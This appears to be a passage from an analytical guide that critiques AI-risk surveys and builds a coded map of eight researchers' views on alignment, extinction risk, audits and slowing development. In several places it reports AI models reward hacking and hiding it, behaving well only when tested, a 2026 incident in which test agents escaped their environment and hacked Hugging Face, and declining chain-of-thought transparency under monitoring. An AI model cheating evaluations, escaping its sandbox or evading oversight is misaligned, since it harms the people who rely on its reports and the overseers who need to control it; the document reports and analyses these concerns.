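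These are clusters of beliefs, and they don't show that researchers fall neatly into two camps. On most of the statements that define the clusters, the average answer was close to neutral. A position map of 20 people could hardly have revealed the pattern, because with so few people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Field linked beliefs with correlations of 0.25 or more.

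The survey's best-known result is that 78% of the experts (77% in the body of the paper) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That sounds like strong support for the worried side. But 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, the overlap must be at least

77% + 43% − 100% = 20%

So at least a fifth of the experts accepted both. They may reasonably think that researchers should pay attention to a danger that other people exaggerate. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how alarmed the experts are.

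Another figure is wrong in the abstract, which reports that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and another group knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or heard of it without knowing more, which is still a strikingly large share.

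Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation may also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also had participants read a short passage, which for some was a warning about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. That result doesn't support the explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

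### Following a headline to Cybernews

Most people will learn about a survey through a news report, which may have simplified it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The result matches a survey of 103 researchers by the online publication Cybernews. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* ("Does AI threaten humanity?") reports that nearly 40% of them wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

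"More than half" is therefore correct, at about 55%, but "stopping" is accurate for only about 16 people, who wanted development to stop for a while. On a position map, "AI companies should slow down" and "AI companies should pause" would be separate claims, and neither has a majority in the survey. Most people who want a suspension would presumably also accept a slowdown, but Cybernews had them choose one answer.

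Even the combined majority is uncertain. If the 103 researchers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be from 45% to 65%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk") reports that the survey ran online from 1 to 9 October and was open to people who had contributed to AI papers, including preprints. AI Impacts surveys a much narrower group. The survey also ran only a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put the danger in the news.

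Alliancy's opening also leaves out a condition. It says that nearly two thirds of the researchers found it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years, but Playtech makes clear that the question was about AI capable of improving itself. Of those asked, 30.4% found a major risk from such a system very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Fewer than half thought that this ability already existed or would arrive within two years. Someone could easily accept that self-improving AI would pose a major risk and still doubt that it will arrive soon enough to do so within five years.

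### Dietterich's objection to the questions

A critic might reply that going back to the original survey doesn't help if its questions were loaded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

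That is a good objection to quoting a conditional answer as a forecast, but it is weaker against the survey's most quoted figure. As Portfolio describes it, the general question behind that figure asks for the chance that future advances in AI cause extinction or a similar loss of power, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero.

But asking about extinction at all may make it seem more likely, and the wording clearly affects the answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. A respondent who had to name a mechanism might well give a lower figure, or a higher one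 after thinking of several.

Dietterich's refusal also shows a limit of Grace's neutral invitations, which keep sceptics from staying away at the start but can't keep them from leaving once they see the questions. If enough of them leave, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts hadn't recruited from the main AI ethics conferences.

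Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She is right. Even a survey with slightly loaded questions is more informative about the views of hundreds of unknown researchers than a guess based on a dozen famous ones. Dietterich thought that few respondents analyze the risk carefully before answering. That is probably true too, but it weakens their answers as evidence about the danger more than as evidence about researchers' opinions.

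In the survey, Dietterich is one of thousands of people who didn't respond, but a position map can name him, give his objection and the date, and show that he rejected the question.

### When a map and a survey disagree

| What differs | What to suspect first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows more worry than the survey | The mapmaker chose people who write about the danger, and the sceptics' cells are empty | How many "not stated" cells belong to researchers outside AI safety |
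| The survey shows more worry than the map | People on the map keep quiet in public, or sceptics left the survey | Employers' restrictions, the response rate and the point at which people stopped answering |
| The percentages for "AI risk" are far apart | One question is about likelihood and the other about priorities, or one contains a condition | The exact wording of both |
| The survey shows broad agreement and the map shows a split | The survey's statement is weak enough for both sides to accept | Whether respondents also accepted a statement that points the other way |
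| Both cover the same people, but opinions have moved | The survey is older than its publication date suggests | The map's entries from the month when people answered |
| People give one reason in papers and another in interviews | Journals have no room for the second reason | Which reason the person would keep if they had to drop one |
| Two news reports give different results for one survey | A journalist combined answers or left out a condition | The questions and totals from whoever ran the survey |

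## A worked map of eight researchers and five claims in late 2026

This map covers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Arvind Narayanan, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru, a list meant to span different schools of thought about AI. Its percentages therefore describe these eight people, not AI researchers in general.

The five claims are:

1. No known method reliably aligns AI more capable than people.
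2. The chance that AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human control this century is at least 10%.
3. Advanced AI trained by present methods will by default pursue goals its makers did not intend.
4. Frontier developers should face mandatory independent audits.
5. Frontier development should be slowed or halted now.

The map uses the same six codes as before, with the labels "stated", "reworded" and "implied", and runs to 5 December 2026. An empty cell is marked "not stated" if the person has said something on the subject that doesn't settle the claim. It has a dash if that person's view wasn't searched for by name, so they may well have published one.

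### What the eight have said

Bengio gave his latest interview in late November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He said that AI companies "don't really know how to deal with the misalignment problem" and that present training leads "almost systematically" to reward hacking, in which a system prefers to cheat and hide it. He considers it urgent to stop the advance towards systems that nobody is sure how to control. These statements cover claims 1, 3 and 5. He gave no probability, and called the right kind of regulation and oversight "an interesting discussion", so the interview doesn't settle his position on claims 2 and 4. The Wall Street Journal's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, from October 2025, also supports the entries for claims 1 and 3, because he said there that models' safety instructions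 don't work reliably enough.

Christiano gave three public lectures in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and defines a takeover as AI systems being in control and a person who wanted to stop them being as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. His September figure of 15% over three years already passes the threshold in claim 2, with more than 70 years of the century left.

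On a podcast the same month, he may have raised his one-year figure from September's 4%, but the evidence is too weak to record a change. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That description also fits 4% if he was thinking in ratios, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. On audits, he wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. That is close to claim 4, but it mentions neither auditors nor a legal duty.

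The evidence for Yudkowsky's positions is second-hand. International Business Times summarises his 2025 book with Soares as arguing that the goals specified in training won't remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and reports that he wants a hard stop on training superhuman AI. His colleague Aaron Scher told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Scher was speaking for their institute, so his statement can't fill Yudkowsky's cell in the map, but the book's warning about present methods would be wrong if one of those methods were reliable.

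Yudkowsky's entry for claim 2 is "accepts", marked as implied, because his near-certainty of catastrophe applies only if somebody builds superhuman AI. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 95%. His overall estimate would be below 10% only if he thought the chance of anybody building it this century was below about 10.5% (0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105). If he thought it that unlikely, he would have had little reason to propose bombing data centres that break a treaty, as he did in 2023.

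In October 2026, Hinton put the chance of extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20%. This just reaches the threshold in claim 2, which also covers a longer period and a broader outcome. The best evidence for his position on claim 1 is his remark at a Geneva conference in 2026, reported by International Business Times, that "we don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI". This suggests he thinks we have no reliable way to align it, since we would know if we had one. His position on claim 5 is less clear. He signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but a person could support that and be content for companies to keep improving today's models. Christiano's talks were part of the Hinton Lectures, a series Hinton hosts, but hosting them doesn't show that Hinton agrees with them.

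Shah's views come mostly from an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 4 December 2025, in which he stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google. He rejects claim 3 because he doesn't expect AI to develop catastrophic goals by default. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises him as thinking catastrophic misalignment "plausible but unlikely", but without a number this doesn't show where he stands on claim 2. When asked what outsiders should push for, Shah recommended third-party audits with a public, partly redacted report. He didn't say a law should require them, and he worried that some evaluators couldn't keep information about weapons as secure as Google can.

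His position on claim 5 comes from "The case for reasoning transparency", a September 2026 essay he wrote with his colleague Anca Dragan, published on the DeepMind Institute's website. They want developers to keep a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it answers, readable by people and to monitor it for deception. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026) ("DeepMind co-founder warns"), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, adds that they think companies can keep developing more capable models as long as they design this transparency in. His position is therefore classified as "rejects with a condition".

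Narayanan's entries rest on the November 2025 essay in Asterisk. In it, he and his co-authors agree that alignment is unsolved and that on the current trajectory AI will stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. The essay also recommends that independent auditors check frontier systems regularly, during training and at the end. It doesn't call the audits mandatory, but it presents its policy points as ideas for legislation, so "accepts" is a fair code. On claim 2, Narayanan objects to estimates of this kind.

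LeCun rejects claim 2 outright. He told Fortune in October 2026 that he wasn't worried at all about AI causing human extinction, according to De Agostini (2026) in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* ("Yann LeCun against Anthropic's CEO"). He worries more about large companies shaping the rules to keep out competitors. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) ("Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, says he has no fear") reports that he wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of research. This implies he rejects a slowdown, as he did more bluntly in 2023. His position on claim 4 remains unclear, because an audit could examine products as well as research.

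Gebru, a former Google researcher known for her work on AI ethics, is one of six people pictured in McQue's (2026) guide to the debate, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. All five of her cells have dashes. Filling them with the positions of her co-author Emily Bender would map Gebru by camp, and co-authors can disagree about audits.

### The table

| | 1. No reliable method | 2. At least 10% | 3. Unintended goals by default | 4. Mandatory audits | 5. Slow or halt now |
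|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Accepts (implied), 2026, International Business Times | Accepts (reworded), Oct 2026, DoNews | – | – | Not stated |
| Bengio | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2026, CBS News | Not stated | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2026, CBS News | Not stated | Accepts (stated), Nov 2026, CBS News |
| Yudkowsky | Accepts (implied), 2025 book, International Business Times | Accepts (implied), 2025 book, International Business Times | Accepts (reworded), 2025 book, International Business Times | – | Accepts (reworded), Sept 2026, International Business Times |
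| Christiano | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2026, Christiano and Wiblin | Accepts (stated), Sept 2026, his personal statement | Accepts (implied), Nov 2026, Christiano and Wiblin | Not stated | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2026, Christiano and Wiblin |
| Shah | Not stated | Not stated | Rejects (reworded), Dec 2025, 80,000 Hours | Not stated | Rejects with a condition (reworded), Sept 2026, 凤凰网 |
| Narayanan | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2025, Asterisk | Not stated; objects to such estimates | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2025, Asterisk | Accepts (reworded), Nov 2025, Asterisk | – |
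| LeCun | Not stated | Rejects (reworded), Oct 2026, De Agostini | Not stated; rejects the premise | Not stated | Rejects (implied), Oct 2026, De Agostini |
| Gebru | – | – | – | – | – |

Half of the 40 cells contain no position. Nine of them have dashes, and a few days of searching would probably fill most of those. The other 11 are harder to fill because the researchers have discussed the subject without saying whether they agree with the claim.

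### Four cells that another coder might decide differently

*Shah on claim 3.* Shah rejects the idea that AI will by default acquire ambitious goals such as taking over the world. But the claim is only about "goals its makers did not intend". He told 80,000 Hours that developers could quite easily accidentally train an AI to deceive them, and that this may even be likely. In that case, he would expect the AI to cheat to get a high score within a week or a month at most, because companies train models on tasks no longer than that. Developers don't intend that either, so a coder who reads the claim literally could enter "accepts".

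The claim is at fault because it combines two predictions, that AI will by default cheat for reward and that it will by default develop long-term goals that conflict with people's. Bengio accepts the claim mainly because of the first prediction, which Shah might accept too. Yudkowsky argues for the second, and Shah rejects it. Christiano fears that the first problem could escalate into the second, and he and Shah seem to differ most on this. A better map would give each prediction its own column.

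*LeCun on claim 3.* In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's platform. De Agostini reports LeCun as saying that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, in an environment full of holes. Christiano, by contrast, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would (Christiano and Wiblin). A coder could reasonably take LeCun's explanation as a rejection of claim 3.

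LeCun's position on claim 3 is hard to record because the claim concerns advanced AI trained by present methods, and he doubts that such a thing can exist. In June he allowed that better language models could be one path to humanlike intelligence, though a slow one, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In a September lecture in Paris, covered by Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) ("language models won't lead to human intelligence"), he said that they were not a viable path. On his June view, he can accept or reject the claim like anyone else, but on his September view, it concerns a machine that he thinks nobody will build. The note on his row should also mention that his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative.

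He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a natural drive to dominate. That answers a narrower question, since an AI could pursue the wrong goal without wanting to dominate anybody.

On claim 5, Christiano's own statements are more cautious than two reports that he wants a slowdown. Wiblin, introducing the lectures, says Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, and thezvi, summarising the podcast, says he calls for a pause in algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. In the first lecture, Christiano himself said that people "may need to slow down or stop development along the current trajectory", and on the podcast he called it "pretty likely" that they would need to slow the process in some way.

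The table has "accepts" because the two writers summarised different appearances and reached much the same reading. A coder who counts only a person's own words as evidence would enter "undecided".

*Shah on claim 1.* Shah's statements can be read as either rejecting or accepting this claim. He thinks that the ordinary methods companies already use, improved as problems appear, will probably prevent a catastrophe, which suggests that he rejects it. But he also said that these methods' success on today's models isn't much evidence about future ones, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose arguments people can't follow, have hardly arisen yet. On that basis, no method is *known* to be reliable, and he accepts the claim. "Not stated" is the safest code until somebody asks him whether he means that the methods work or that they probably will.

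### Counting agreement

"Rejects with a condition" counts as a rejection here, and the empty cells include both the dashes and the "not stated" entries.

| Claim | Accept | Reject | Empty | Agreement without empty cells | Agreement with empty cells | If every empty cell became "accepts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No reliable method | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
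| 2. At least 10% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| 3. Unintended goals by default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| 4. Mandatory audits | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| 5. Slow or halt now | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

No claim reaches an 80% threshold, because at most five of the eight researchers accept any one claim. Claim 1 comes closest, with five acceptances and no rejections. But none of the five used quite the map's wording, and two of the entries are implied rather than stated.

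The 100% agreement on audits reflects only Narayanan's position. The rest of the column is empty because the claim is about mandatory audits, while Shah recommends audits and Christiano wants behaviour that outsiders can verify. If the claim were "outside experts should examine frontier developers' safety practices", Shah would also agree, and Christiano probably would too. But a legislator drafting a bill needs to know researchers' views on mandatory audits, and the map is nearly useless for that.

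The disputed codes matter most for claim 5. If Christiano's entry became "undecided", agreement among the five people with a position would fall from a 60% majority to 40%. For claim 3, changing Shah to "accepts" would raise agreement from 80% to 100%, while changing LeCun to "rejects" would lower it to 67%.

The rows give a different picture from the totals. Yudkowsky and Christiano accept the same four claims, despite their old reputations as pessimist and optimist. Narayanan accepts three, as many as Bengio and one more than Hinton. Hinton's count is lower partly because of the dashes in his row, but anyone who had classed Narayanan as a sceptic would still have got both of Narayanan's entries on alignment wrong.

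### Reasons for accepting claim 1

| | Why no known method is reliable | What they want done about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | People have never created beings smarter than themselves, so nobody knows what will happen | Caution |
| Bengio | Training rewards cheating, and models behave well when they know that someone is testing them | A halt to more capable systems, and a different way of training |
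| Yudkowsky | Engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they can't inspect a system's plans, and its goals will change | A ban on training superhuman AI |
| Christiano | Models learn to want high scores, and punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly | A slowdown, with better security and governance |
| Narayanan | Today's systems are still misaligned, and evaluations often miss it | Controls that work even if alignment fails |

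Bengio's and Christiano's reasons are nearly the same. Bengio compared present training to rewarding drivers for arriving sooner while putting speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever ones may hack the detectors. Christiano's worry about punishing models for cheating is the same problem from the developer's side. Both also cite the Hugging Face incident, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence for the claim.

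Narayanan shares part of this reason, since he also expects evaluations to miss misalignment, but he draws a different conclusion. In his essay, he recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe, which a company could do without slowing its research.

Yudkowsky's reasons only partly overlap with the others'. If he is right that a system's goals will change once it can rewrite itself, even training that produced perfectly honest behaviour would not be enough. Hinton has a different reason, which concerns the lack of experience rather than any fault in the training.

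The five researchers who accept claim 1 disagree about what would make it false. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a training method that wouldn't lead to reward hacking. If the method worked and companies adopted it, Bengio and Christiano would lose their main reason for accepting the claim. Yudkowsky probably wouldn't change his position, and Narayanan would still want the other controls.

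### Replacing two names

All four rejections in the map come from LeCun and Shah. Without them, it would contain no recorded disagreement at all.

Suppose Soares took LeCun's place and Bilal Chughtai took Shah's. Chughtai is a natural substitute because he worked on safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind until July 2026. He says that people need to pace AI development to a speed society can handle (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans*). With these two, all five people with a position would accept claim 5. If Andrew Ng and Guillaume Verdon replaced Yudkowsky and Christiano instead, and Ng still held his 2023 view of a pause, only one of five would accept it. Acceptance of claim 5 can thus range from 20% to 100%, even though each list contains well-known names.

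Only claim 1 would still have more acceptances than rejections after any two researchers were replaced. In the worst case, two people who reject it would replace two of the five who accept it, leaving three acceptances and two rejections. The same change would leave claim 3 with two acceptances and three rejections, and claim 2 with one acceptance and three rejections. Claim 1 would no longer be unanimous if even one new researcher rejected it.

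Positions on mandatory audits would also remain scarce. Seven of the eight cells are empty, so at least five would stay empty no matter who joined the list.

### Cells likely to go out of date

Shah's entry for claim 3 is a year old, and much of the evidence he discussed has changed since. He told 80,000 Hours that most examples of AI scheming looked like role-play or like a model defending values that were arguably good. The Hugging Face incident came seven months later. He also expected people to be able to monitor chains of thought for another four or five years, but 凤凰网 reports that by September he and Dragan saw a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

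Some of Shah's colleagues have become more alarmed. *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Josh Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety team in August and wrote of "a terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years. This is a good reason to ask Shah again before relying on the cell. It isn't evidence that he has changed his mind, though, and people who resign over a danger are usually more worried than those who stay.

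Narayanan's row is also more than a year old, but his entries on alignment look less likely to be out of date, because nothing since then suggests anyone has solved alignment. LeCun's entries on claims 2 and 5 are probably the most stable in the table. He rejected both ideas in 2023, and his new company depends on his being right about the limits of present AI.

The audit column should fill up soon, because interviewers can now ask researchers about a specific plan. In September, Amodei proposed giving independent auditors the same access to frontier models that employees have.

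Claim 5 will go out of date even if nobody changes their mind, because it contains the word "now". If companies slowed down in 2027, Bengio could reject a further slowdown without changing his view. The column heading should therefore read "should be slowed or halted as of December 2026", with a new column for any later date.
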